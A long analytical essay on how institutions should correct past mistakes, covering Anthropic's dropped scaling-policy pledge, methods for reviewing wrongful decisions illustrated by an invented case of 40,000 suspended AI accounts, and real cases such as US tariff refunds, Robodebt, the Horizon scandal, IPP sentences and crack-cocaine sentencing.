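Exemptions let existing users continue under the old rule while newcomers follow the corrected one. This fully protects people who relied on the old rule, but it can preserve the error for decades. In 1970 the US Congress introduced national pollution standards for new power plants and largely exempted existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running instead of replacing them. An exemption should therefore have an end date or cover only people who need it, as when regulators keep a withdrawn medicine available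 for certain patients.

Compensation lets an institution correct the error at once. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned many semi-automatic weapons and bought more than 600,000 guns from their owners. The owners had bought most of these guns lawfully, and payment gave them a reason to hand over guns that the police might never have found. But money is a poor substitute for some losses, such as years spent in the wrong job, and working out what each person lost can take a long time.

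For most mistaken safety rules, the best starting point seems to be early warning, a short notice period, and compensation for large losses that people could not have avoided. If the old rule was dangerously lax, the institution should skip the notice period and pay more compensation.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

The same questions apply when a company breaks a promise about its own conduct. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pause training or delay release if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but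 turned some stronger future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available.
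- Governments had acted slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Competition made all of this harder. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

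Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the pledge distorted the company's judgement of risk. He says that finding a model too dangerous could have forced a very damaging pause, so there was enormous pressure to find that it was not. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A commenter called aysja replied that this pressure is a reason to doubt whether the company can govern itself, and that removing the pledge leaves it free to release unsafe models. Both points are good, because without the pledge staff have less reason to understate a danger, but the company also has less reason to stop when they report one.

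Karnofsky presents the change mainly as fixing a design flaw, not as responding to new political conditions. That strengthens the complaints of people who relied on the pledge, because Anthropic was better placed than they were to see the flaw. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says he repeatedly told people at the time that the planned security against state hackers was unachievable, and that Anthropic employees dismissed this.

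People also dispute what Anthropic promised. The policy always allowed revision and included an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent ones.

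But employees often described the pledge as much firmer than that. Habryka reports in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees told him more than a dozen times that the pledge bound the company. One employee, Evan Hubinger, publicly scolded a critic for saying that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

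The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions before 2026, so it was reasonable to expect some changes. It was less obvious that the company would remove the pledge altogether. The strongest claims probably come from people who acted before October 2024, while the escape clause was still narrow, or who relied on what employees told them in person. Habryka has a weaker claim to have relied on the pledge, because he expected Anthropic to abandon part of it, though he can still complain that employees misled others.

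In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange about who else was affected. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, listed ways Anthropic had used the pledge, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied.

| Who may have relied | What they may have done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Joined or stayed at Anthropic | Thomas agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment |
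| Safety researchers and funders | Worked on conditional pledges instead of campaigning for a slowdown | Habryka guesses that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to such plans; Karnofsky says most people in AI safety worked on neither pledges nor capability tests |
| Policymakers | Accepted voluntary pledges instead of stricter laws | Ó hÉigeartaigh says Anthropic used the pledge to argue for this; Thomas says the aim was to turn such pledges into law |
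| Investors | Invested because of the pledge | Ó hÉigeartaigh finds this plausible but has not confirmed it; Thomas declined to comment on fundraising |
| Other AI companies | Wrote similar policies | Williams and Freund count eleven, but copying a policy does not show a loss |

This evidence is thin. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in the claims, but he is surprised by how few people have said who promised them what and which decisions they made because of it. But people rarely publish why they took a job, and employees who own shares have little reason to complain. Anthropic could learn much more by asking the people it hired while the pledge was in force.

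The clearest case would be someone who accepted a job in late 2025 because of the pledge. Thomas says staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025, and drafts for at least three months before its release, but a new recruit might have known none of this. Anthropic could easily have warned applicants that the pledge was under review.

US contract law sometimes enforces a promise if the person who made it should have expected someone to rely on it and breaking it would be unjust. Courts can limit the remedy, for example to what the person who relied on the promise lost. Anthropic's right to revise its policy would make such a claim difficult, but the principle is a good ethical guide. The company may owe something to people it encouraged to rely on the pledge, even if dropping the pledge was right.

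Anthropic's replacements for the pledge do little for those people, though they may help the public. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund think these improve transparency but rely too much on the company's own account. They suggest adding firm commitments, such as minimum spending on the goals or board approval before releasing highly capable models.

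Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use the escape clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because abandoning the pledge at the last moment would send a worse signal to other companies. These are good reasons not to wait for a crisis, but they don't explain why outsiders got no warning.

Losing the pledge harms the public, including people who had never heard of it, unless the pledge was a mistake, in which case keeping it would have left everyone exposed to distorted judgements of risk. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer honesty to a pledge that the company would not keep. Even the critics mostly don't ask Anthropic to restore the pledge because people relied on it. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody thinks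 Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable but insists that the company should answer for breaking its word.

Reliance is a good reason to demand an apology, earlier warnings and help for anyone who can show a real loss. The decision to restore the pledge should depend on whether it would make people safer, rather than on reliance. Anthropic will also find it harder to persuade people next time. Mowshowitz now reads its commitments as statements of intent, and the company had already revised version 3.0 four times by July 2026.

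## Choosing a review procedure

An institution that has decided to correct its past actions still has to find the ones that were wrong. It can do this in three main ways:

- review on application: it reopens only the cases of people who ask
- group review: it finds every case of a certain kind and re-examines them all
- automatic reversal: it undoes every action of a certain kind without examining each one

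Review on application is cheap but misses everyone who never asks. Group review misses far fewer people, but it is slow and expensive. Automatic reversal is quick and misses almost nobody, but it also reverses correct decisions. The best choice depends on how often the old decisions were wrong, how many people would apply, and how harmful it is to reverse a correct one.

### An invented case of 40,000 suspended accounts

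Suppose an AI developer discovers that its moderators misread a safety rule and suspended 40,000 accounts because of it. It doesn't know how many of those suspensions were wrong, so it picks 400 of the accounts at random and reviews them under the corrected rule. It finds that it should not have suspended 240 of them, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far off a sample of this size might plausibly be, is:

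0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.05

So the developer wrongly suspended about 24,000 accounts (probably between 22,000 and 26,000). The other 16,000 or so suspensions were correct. At $15 a review, the sample costs $6,000, which is cheap given how much of the decision depends on it.

If the developer waits for appeals and 10% of users apply, it will review 4,000 accounts for $60,000. If the error rate among applicants is also 60%, it will restore 2,400 accounts and miss 21,600 others that should be restored. Reviewing all 40,000 would cost $600,000 and miss none, as long as the reviewers made no mistakes. Restoring every account would cost almost nothing, but 16,000 users would get back accounts they should have lost.

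The developer could also start with a screen, a quick automated check that flags the accounts most likely to deserve suspension. Suppose the screen flags 90% of the rightly suspended accounts and 5% of the wrongly suspended ones. The developer then restores the 24,400 unflagged accounts immediately, 1,600 of them wrongly, and reviews the other 15,600 for $234,000.

| Procedure | Accounts reviewed | Cost of reviews | Wrong suspensions missed | Accounts wrongly restored |
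|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review on application | 4,000 | $60,000 | 21,600 | 0 |
| Group review | 40,000 | $600,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic reversal | 0 | $0 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Screen, then review of the rest | 15,600 | $234,000 | 0 | 1,600 |

The screen also saves time. If reviewers can handle 1,000 accounts a week, reviewing every account takes 40 weeks, and half of the wrongly suspended users wait more than 20 weeks. With the screen, 95% of those users get their accounts back immediately, and the reviewers finish in about 16 weeks.

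Whether the developer should restore everyone depends on how the two kinds of mistake compare. Let s be the average harm of leaving a wrong suspension in place, and r the average harm of restoring an account that deserved its suspension. Without a screen, restoring no one does 24,000s of harm and restoring everyone does 16,000r. Restoring everyone is therefore better if:

16,000r < 24,000s, or r < 1.5s

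At the two ends of the confidence interval, the limit is about 1.2 and 1.9 instead of 1.5. A developer might well accept this for a rule about spam. It should be much more careful if a few of the 16,000 users were trying to build weapons, because a handful of them could push the average harm far above the limit even if the rest were harmless. (Early release from prison raises the same worry about reoffending.)

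The accounts that pass the screen include 22,800 wrong suspensions and only 1,600 right ones, so restoring them all is better than restoring none unless a wrong return does more than 14 times the harm of a wrong suspension. Reviewing these accounts as well would cost another $366,000 and prevent 1,600 wrong returns. The developer should pay for this only if a typical wrong return does more than about $229 of harm, and it should also count the harm of making 22,800 innocent users wait.

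These results are uncertain because a sample of 400 contains just 160 rightly suspended accounts on which to test the screen. If the screen lets 16 of them through, the number of wrong returns among all 40,000 accounts could plausibly range from about 850 to 2,350. The test will also overstate the screen's accuracy if the developer built the screen using the same accounts.

A company that reviews only appeals, as AI companies often do, can't tell how many of the other suspensions were wrong, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those suspended. People who know they did nothing wrong may be more likely to appeal, but so may spammers with a business to protect.

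### When people have to ask

Review on application works best when people know about the mistake, have a lot at stake and can afford help. Many of the businesses that paid President Trump's emergency tariffs were in this position. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 statute on national emergencies did not allow him to impose them. He had justified some of the tariffs as a defence against fentanyl smuggling, but the Court ruled on his legal powers, not on whether that danger was real. By then the government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers.

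On 4 March, Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade ordered customs to remove the tariffs from every importer's bills, except bills that were already final. The order covered importers who had not sued as well as the roughly 2,500 who had, according to Skadden's *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court’s IEEPA Ruling* (2026). The government had told the judge that its computers could not yet make refunds automatically on that scale.

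Customs built an online system called CAPE, which opened on 20 April. Importers had to upload a list of the entries (customs records of imported goods) on which they had paid the tariffs (Mondaq, *IEEPA Tariff Refund Process Launches Today*, 2026). Customs then worked out what it owed them. So although the judge had ordered relief for everyone, only importers who uploaded a list got any.

Those importers got their money quickly. They and their brokers had filed 252,496 declarations by 31 July, and customs had approved nearly $100 billion, according to Avcioglu's *Trump administration certifies nearly $100B in tariff refunds after court rulings* (2026). By early October the government had paid about $126 billion, including interest, according to Mondaq's *Relief In Sight* (2026). A later court filing put refunds at $130.94 billion on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *US companies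 sue for US$31 billion in tariff refunds*. The newspaper describes this as the amount the government had accepted, but it is probably the amount approved or paid, because customs already had about $138 billion in processing.

Even so, the court estimated that the government could keep roughly $30 billion. Judge Eaton believed that those missing out were overwhelmingly small importers who found filing too much trouble or had never heard of the system, and who "will never take advantage of CAPE" (quoted in Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*, 2026). *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some people who bought goods from abroad online could not claim because a delivery company or other third party was the official importer.

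Others applied but failed on technicalities. By late June the system had rejected 4.36 million entries, and Mondaq's *CBP CAPE Phase 2 Update* (2026) lists wrong entry numbers and misaligned spreadsheet columns among the causes. In November the government was holding about 18,000 refunds, worth $737 million, because it had no bank details for the recipients, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

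Finality was a much bigger obstacle. The government says customs has only 90 days to reopen a bill on its own, after which each importer needs its own court order. In October customs started refunding final bills, but only for importers who had sued. The government argues that judges cannot order refunds for anyone who has not sued. Importers reply that Congress gave the trade court wider powers than other courts, and that making everyone sue wastes effort and treats similar businesses differently (National Law Review, *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*, 2026).

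On 8 October Judge Eaton allowed one company, Freestyle World, to represent all the importers who had not sued. These importers don't have to do anything to join, but Legal 500's *IEEPA Refund Class Certified* (2026) warns that the ruling did not yet order the government to pay them. In November the company's lawyers asked for automatic refunds for the whole group, and the government had until 9 December to respond. *Customs Working On Next Phases For IEEPA Refund System* (McLoone, 2026) reported that Customs is also working on refunds for more kinds of entry.

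An institution that is free to choose its procedure should not make people apply in a case like this one, even if the government is right about what judges can order. Customs has records of the payments and knows that the tariffs were unlawful, so there is very little to decide about each importer, and requiring an application mostly creates ways for a good claim to fail.

Automatic refunds would still have one weakness, because the money would go to the importer even if its customers bore the cost through higher prices. Some shoppers have sued retailers for a share. The retailers answer that these customers received their goods at the price they agreed to pay.

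### When the institution looks for the cases itself

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with defendants' hairs under a microscope. Two hairs can look alike, but nobody knows how many people have hair that looks the same. In July 2013 the Justice Department announced a review of the examiners' reports and testimony from before 2000, after DNA tests had cleared several men convicted partly on hair evidence.

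The FBI worked with the Innocence Project, which represents people it believes were wrongly convicted, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). They looked for testimony that went beyond the science. As Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here’s how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains, some examiners had claimed that a hair came from one particular person, and others had put a probability on a match without any basis.

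By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases. In 268 of them, an examiner had given evidence against the defendant at trial, and the testimony contained errors in 257 (96%), according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death. The FBI found errors in 33 of their cases, and nine of the 35 had already been executed. 26 of 28 examiners had made such errors in testimony or reports, according to the joint announcement in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015).

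These rates measure faulty testimony, not wrongful convictions. Many of the defendants may have been guilty, and prosecutors often had other evidence. But without a group review, nobody would have known that the fault was almost universal, because a defendant who reads his own transcript sees only one expert testifying confidently.

The review was slow. The government had identified nearly 3,000 cases, though several hundred dropped out for reasons such as the lack of a conviction, according to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. At the average pace of the first twenty months, even 2,500 cases would have taken more than eight years. The FBI had its own laboratory reports but needed local police and prosecutors to find the trial transcripts. By April 2015 they had not answered its requests in about 700 cases.

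The review also left out cases from state and local laboratories, although the FBI had trained many of their hair examiners. The National Institute of Justice notes that many people asked what could be done about those cases.

After the review found an error, defendants still had to go to court themselves to reopen their convictions, and state prosecutors could object. Officials promised to notify the defendants, according to Biometric Update's *FBI made forensic errors in hair analysis for decades*, and the Justice Department offered DNA tests and agreed not to use missed deadlines against them in federal cases. The number of defendants who received a notice is much harder to find than the number of transcripts that contained errors. An institution that runs a group review should publish both numbers, because finding an error doesn't help a defendant who never hears about it.

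Some defendants did win. In January 2016 a Massachusetts judge ordered a new trial for George Perrot, who had spent 30 years in prison for rape after an FBI examiner linked a hair to him. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out John Ausby's 1972 murder conviction. The government admitted that the hair testimony against him was false but argued that the jury would have convicted him anyway. Courts have accepted that argument in other prisoners' cases.

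A group review should start with the people who have the most to lose from delay. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Laboratory* (2014) examines how an earlier Justice Department task force, set up in 1996, managed its review of cases involving 13 FBI examiners. The task force took almost five years to identify all the death-row prisoners whose cases were affected. Texas executed one of them, Benjamin Boyle, in 1997, before anyone had reviewed his case. An independent scientist later found that the science did not support the laboratory's work in his case.

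### Reversing a whole class at once

Automatic reversal is easiest to justify when the institution owes people money and each case would be expensive to check. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and assumed they had earned it evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year. The government treated the difference between this average and the income they had reported as undeclared income, and expected people to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

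Individual appeals did little to stop this. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard these appeals found that averaging could not prove a debt. The government accepted their decisions without appealing to a higher court, but kept using the method on everyone else. A serious weakness of review on application is that an institution can keep conceding single cases without admitting the general mistake.

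In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Six months later it promised to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. Most people did not have to apply, though some had to update their bank details. By the time the court approved a class settlement in 2021, the refund total had grown to A$751 million. This was the amount the government had collected out of about A$1.76 billion it had unlawfully claimed from some 433,000 people. It repaid that amount, cancelled the rest and added A$112 million in the settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

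Some of these people had probably been overpaid benefits, and the refunds let them keep the excess. But to find them, the government would have had to reconstruct the fortnightly earnings of hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom it had already wronged. Letting a few people keep money they did not deserve was clearly better.

Criminal convictions are a harder case, because reversing them in bulk clears some guilty people. In 2012 investigators in Massachusetts learned that Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, had reported results for samples she had never tested. More than 20,000 cases were in doubt. The state at first left defendants to apply to a court for relief, but years later most still had not. Many had pleaded guilty to minor offences and finished their sentences, although they could still lose a job, a home or the right to stay in the country because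 of a drug conviction.

In January 2017 the state's highest court refused to dismiss all the cases at once and gave prosecutors 90 days to name the convictions they wanted to keep and could prove again without Dookhan's work. By April they had given up 21,587 cases and kept only a few hundred. This was a clever way to sort the cases because prosecutors knew which defendants worried them and now had to work to keep each conviction. Previously, each defendant had to work to overturn one.

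The court went further in 2018 over a second chemist, Sonja Farak, who had used drugs from the laboratory where she worked. It dismissed about 16,000 more cases. These included every case her laboratory had handled in her last four years there, because she had also tampered with samples her colleagues were testing. The state later agreed to refund up to $14 million in fees to defendants in both scandals.

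The British Parliament reversed convictions by statute. From 1999, accounting software called Horizon showed shortfalls in post office branches where no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in these branches, mostly after the Post Office prosecuted them. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions together, but by January 2024 courts had overturned fewer than 100. Many of the other people convicted no longer trusted the courts or could not face another case. A television drama that month made the scandal a national issue, and within days the government promised a new law to reverse the convictions.

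The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect on 24 May 2024 and quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without requiring anyone to apply. It covers people convicted of theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences at a post office that was using Horizon at the time. Officials can check these criteria from records, without deciding who was telling the truth about the money.

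Ministers accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people. To limit the harm, they required people to sign a statement that they were innocent before claiming compensation, which can be a fixed £600,000. It was sensible to separate clearing names from paying compensation, because wrongly clearing someone does little harm to others in a case like this and so needs less checking than a large payment.

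Two objections to the Act are more serious. One is that Parliament should not overturn verdicts, because a later government might do the same for its friends. The government answered that the scandal was exceptional, and the Act's narrow wording makes it harder to copy. The other objection is that the Act leaves out people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected. Judges had examined their cases and usually found that the prosecution had not depended on Horizon. But they might have found the same about some of the convictions that Parliament quashed without examining them. Someone who appealed early and lost can therefore be worse off than someone equally guilty who never appealed.

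For most large groups of past actions, the Massachusetts order of 2017 seems the best model. The institution should first review a random sample. If most of the decisions were wrong, it should announce that it will reverse all of them by a fixed date, except those that its staff identify and justify under the corrected rule. If only a few were wrong, reversing everything would do too much harm, so it should use a screen to find the likely errors and review those.

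### Where reviews go wrong

Many reviews fail because the first notice doesn't get people to apply. After Dookhan's conviction, prosecutors in Massachusetts wrote to thousands of defendants that they could challenge their cases, but few responded, and the state's highest court found the letters inadequate. A suspended user may be even harder to reach if the company sends its notice to the account it has locked. The best sign of poor notice is a large gap between the share of people who apply and the share who would win. In the invented case, 60% of users would win but only 10% apply, so the developer should try other ways of reaching the rest before concluding that they don't care.

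People may also stay silent because they fear a worse result. Massachusetts's highest court addressed this in 2015 by ruling that a defendant who won a new trial because of Dookhan's misconduct could not receive a harsher sentence than before. An AI company could similarly promise not to use an appeal to look for unrelated violations, with an exception for serious dangers.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can establish what happened. Before it turned to bulk dismissals, the Massachusetts court had decided that defendants no longer needed to prove that Dookhan had mishandled their own samples if she had signed the certificate. They still had to show that they might not have pleaded guilty if they had known about her misconduct. Without this ruling, most of them would have had to prove something that only Dookhan knew. Reviewers can detect an unfair burden by recording why each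 application fails. If most fail for lack of evidence, and few because the evidence is against them, the results depend mainly on which applicants kept their records.

Deadlines should run from the time people could have learned of the mistake. In 2017 Pennsylvania's highest court let death row prisoner David Chmiel treat the FBI's announcement about hair testimony as a new fact, so his 60 days to file began when the news came out. Importers face a two-year limit for seeking tariff refunds, and the first claims could have expired in February 2027, according to National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* (2026). The trade court has since paused the limit for members of the class, including those who don't know the case exists. To check whether a deadline is fair, an institution can review a sample of the applications it rejected as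 late. If they would have succeeded about as often as applications filed on time, the deadline is shutting out good claims.

Staff who made or defended the original decisions should not decide the outcome of the review. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted its own branch managers and failed to tell them about known problems with Horizon. In Massachusetts, state lawyers first suggested that Farak had misused drugs for only a few months, when she had done so for about eight years, and a judge later found that two of the lawyers had misled the court. The FBI's hair review was more credible because defence lawyers' groups took part. An institution that uses its own staff can give outsiders a random sample of the cases the staff have already reviewed, without the results, and ask them to review each one. If the outsiders reverse many more decisions than the staff did, the staff are probably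 protecting the old rule.

Lost records can make a review look more successful than it is, because institutions tend to count only the cases they could check. Signs of this include a large or growing number of cases marked "unable to determine", or a total smaller than the number of people affected. Suppose the invented developer has deleted the messages behind 8,000 of its 40,000 suspensions. A sample of the other 32,000 cannot establish the error rate for these, but if the rate is the same, 4,800 of them were wrong. Reviewers can no longer find out which, so the developer should restore all the affected accounts unless other records point to a serious danger.

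## Reopening detention and sentences that were meant to protect the public

Releasing a prisoner may endanger others even if the reason for holding him was bad, a risk that seldom arises when the wrong importer gets a refund. A type of sentence based on a false belief about who is dangerous will still keep some dangerous people locked up, because it is applied to so many. Reviewers can't identify those people from the original mistake alone, so they also need evidence about each person's current risk. England has left the original mistake and current risk to different bodies, with poor results. In the United States, judges correcting sentences for crack cocaine could consider both at once, and researchers later checked what happened to the people they released.

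### England's sentence with no end date

From April 2005, courts in England and Wales could sentence people to imprisonment for public protection (IPP). The judge set a minimum term as punishment. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. Once released, he could be sent back to prison if he broke the conditions of his licence. Offenders under 18 could get an almost identical sentence, detention for public protection.

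The sentence depended on judges being able to tell who would cause serious harm in future, and for many adults the law largely decided this for them. It listed 153 violent and sexual offences, ranging from assault causing minor injury to manslaughter. If an adult convicted of one of these already had a conviction for another, the judge had to presume that he was dangerous unless this would be unreasonable. If the new offence also carried a maximum of ten years or more, the judge had to impose an indeterminate sentence. The Court of Appeal's *Jay Jermaine Davis v R* (2026), which sets out this history, notes that the statute set no burden or standard of proof for rebutting the presumption.

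A previous conviction is some evidence that a person will offend again, but it is much weaker evidence that he will kill or seriously injure someone. As early as November 2005, the Court of Appeal warned judges in *Lang* that repeated low-level violence did not by itself show a significant risk of serious harm, and that they should usually apply the presumption only if other information supported it.

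Officials had expected the sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population. The number of people in prison serving it peaked at just over 6,000 in 2012, and courts imposed it on 8,711 people in all, according to Webster (2025). In 2008, Parliament removed the presumption and let judges choose other sentences for dangerous adults. In December 2012, Parliament abolished the sentence, but only for new cases.

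People already serving the sentence remained subject to it. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* (2026) puts the latest figures at 856 prisoners who have never been released and 1,415 who are back in prison after a recall. Nearly all of the 856 have passed their minimum terms, and about 80% did so at least ten years ago.

Many of these prisoners had little chance to show that they were safe. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for three men who had stayed in prison past their minimum terms without access to the courses they needed to convince the Parole Board. English judges have accepted that having no release date causes hopelessness, especially in the young, and that this may lead to misconduct in prison and new crimes after release. The Parole Board then has to treat that behaviour as evidence of risk.

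### The argument over resentencing

In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee recommended resentencing everyone still serving an IPP, with a judge deciding what ordinary sentence each person should have received. Most of these people have already been in prison for longer than any ordinary sentence would have kept them, so resentencing would free them however dangerous they are now. Supporters favour releasing them because they have already served what their crimes deserved. Successive governments refused to resentence them because some might still be dangerous, and left release to the Parole Board.

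The Parole Board considers present risk, but it assumes that a prisoner should stay in prison unless it is satisfied that he is safe. A robber with a fixed sentence is released when it ends, even if he will probably rob again. A refusal of parole therefore shows that the Board has doubts about a prisoner, but it does not settle whether those doubts justify still holding him.

Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, led a group that proposed a compromise in 2025. The Parole Board would give each prisoner a release date within two years and say what had to happen before then. The Board would still use its knowledge of individual cases but could no longer postpone release indefinitely. Some prisoners may still be clearly dangerous as their release dates approach, so any such scheme would need a way to bring their cases back for review.

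So far Parliament has mostly helped people who have already been released. Since November 2024 an IPP licence has ended automatically after a qualifying period and enough further time in the community. This had happened to 1,742 people by July 2026, according to a summary of Timpson (2026), in *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending*. In June 2026 the qualifying period before the Parole Board reviews a licence fell from three years to two, according to the Howard League's *Terminating your IPP licence*. These changes are useful because people can be recalled to prison for as long as their licence lasts, but they don't help prisoners who cannot get released in the first place.

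In August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end the sentence, and the Justice Secretary told MPs that legislation would do so before the next election. The Conservatives replied that this could put up to 700 dangerous sex offenders on the streets. London Business News' *Fears as hundreds of sex offenders to be 'let loose'* reports that 379 of the 700 have never been released and 321 went back to prison after committing new offences or breaking their release conditions.

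Some of these people probably are dangerous, so that warning deserves an answer. But its figures group people by the crime they committed up to twenty years ago, which is a poor guide to their risk now. The 321 had also been released before, and the figures don't separate those who committed another serious crime from those who broke a condition such as a curfew. Ministers could answer the warning better by publishing that breakdown than by repeating that the sentence was unjust.

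### Appeals against the original sentence

Prisoners can also ask the Court of Appeal to quash the sentence, but they have to show that it was legally wrong when the judge imposed it, not just that Parliament has since abolished this type of sentence. On 23 April 2026 the court quashed five indeterminate sentences and adjourned a sixth case.

Jay Davis was 19 when he went to a rival's house with a pellet gun and showed it to the rival's mother. The judge thought the offence deserved 18 months, half of it in custody, but found Davis dangerous and so had to give him an indeterminate sentence. Davis spent 15 years in prison before his first release. The Court of Appeal found that the judge had treated Davis's immaturity as a sign of danger, when it was also a reason to expect him to change as he grew up.

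Jerry Tolbert was 14 when he used an imitation gun to steal a phone. The part-time judge who sentenced him thought the sentence was compulsory, but it never was for children. He seems not to have realised until afterwards that Tolbert was 15. Neither lawyer corrected the judge, and nobody appealed for almost eighteen years.

In three other cases the judges had been entitled to find the offender dangerous. But by then the law required them to consider whether a fixed term followed by extra supervision would protect the public well enough, and nothing showed that they had. One of them sentenced Dawayne McLaren for street robberies a few weeks after the 2008 change and gave no sign that he knew he had a choice.

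The 2005 decision in *Lang* had already given judges guidance that young people may change quickly, and it bound all six judges. The appeals therefore depended on judges' failure to apply a sound rule. If they had depended on a change in the law, they would have had to meet the substantial injustice test, which most late appeals in England fail.

The Court of Appeal gave little weight to what the men had done since. Tolbert later received six and a half years for another robbery, but the court held that this was irrelevant to whether the sentence he got at 15 was lawful. It added that later offending might come from a settled tendency to commit crime or from the demoralising effect of the sentence itself, and that "we can never know" how the men would have turned out otherwise.

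This is the right way to judge the original decision, although it means that a man can leave prison without anyone having assessed his present risk. The court did allow for such an assessment. It postponed deciding whether any of the men should be subject to orders restricting their behaviour, such as those used for sex offenders, and gave prosecutors a chance to ask for them, but the prosecutors decided not to.

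The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) had sent three of the six cases to the court, and two of those three succeeded. It can refer a sentence if there is a "real possibility" that the court will not uphold it. By 25 September 2026 it had referred 25 indeterminate sentences that year and was reviewing more than 250 others, mostly on the ground that judges had given too little weight to youth and immaturity. In one of the cases, described by the CCRC (2026), Christopher Brown received a minimum term of 18 months in 2005 for setting fire to two wheelie bins when he was 18, and he is still in custody.

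The CCRC is also searching old cases it had declined to refer, according to The Justice Gap's *Appeal judges to revisit controversial IPPs following five new CCRC referrals*. This is a sensible step towards group review, since a prisoner the CCRC has turned down once may not think to ask again.

Another error concerned the offences rather than the offender's age. Niki Haycock received an IPP sentence in 2006 for offences that the law on IPPs did not cover. Rozenberg (2026), in *Flaw in the IPP system*, reports that the Court of Appeal freed him in August after he had spent nearly 18 years longer in prison than he should have. Comparing the offences on his record with the list in the statute would have revealed the mistake. Officials should run the same check on every remaining case instead of waiting for a lawyer to notice an error.

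Appeals will still not help most of these prisoners. If a man was sentenced at 35 by a judge who applied the presumption correctly, only Parliament can help him. He has no legal error to point to, even if a previous conviction was the main evidence that he would seriously harm anyone.

### Why crack carried a hundred times the penalty

The US Congress made a different mistake about danger in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, which set a minimum of five years in prison for dealing in 500 grams of powder cocaine or 5 grams of crack. The minimum rose to ten years at 5,000 grams of powder or 50 grams of crack. Crack is made by cooking powder cocaine with baking soda and water. A wholesaler with 400 grams of powder faced no minimum sentence, but someone who turned a little of that powder into 5 grams of crack faced at least five years.

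Congress acted in a hurry after the basketball player Len Bias died of a cocaine overdose that June. Many people blamed crack, although he had used powder. Legislators believed that crack was far more addictive than powder and much more closely tied to violence, that it severely harmed babies exposed in the womb, and that it would spread among young people because it was cheap.

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges use, examined these beliefs in several reports. By 2002 it had found that:

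- Powder and crack have the same effects on the body. Smoking crack is more addictive than snorting powder because the drug reaches the brain faster, but injecting powder carries a similar risk.
- Exposure before birth does the same harm whichever form the mother used, and much less harm than people had feared.
- About three-quarters of federal crack offenders had no weapon themselves, and very few had used one.
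- The feared epidemic among young people had not happened.
- Two-thirds of those sentenced for crack were street-level dealers, although Congress had said it was aiming at serious and major traffickers.

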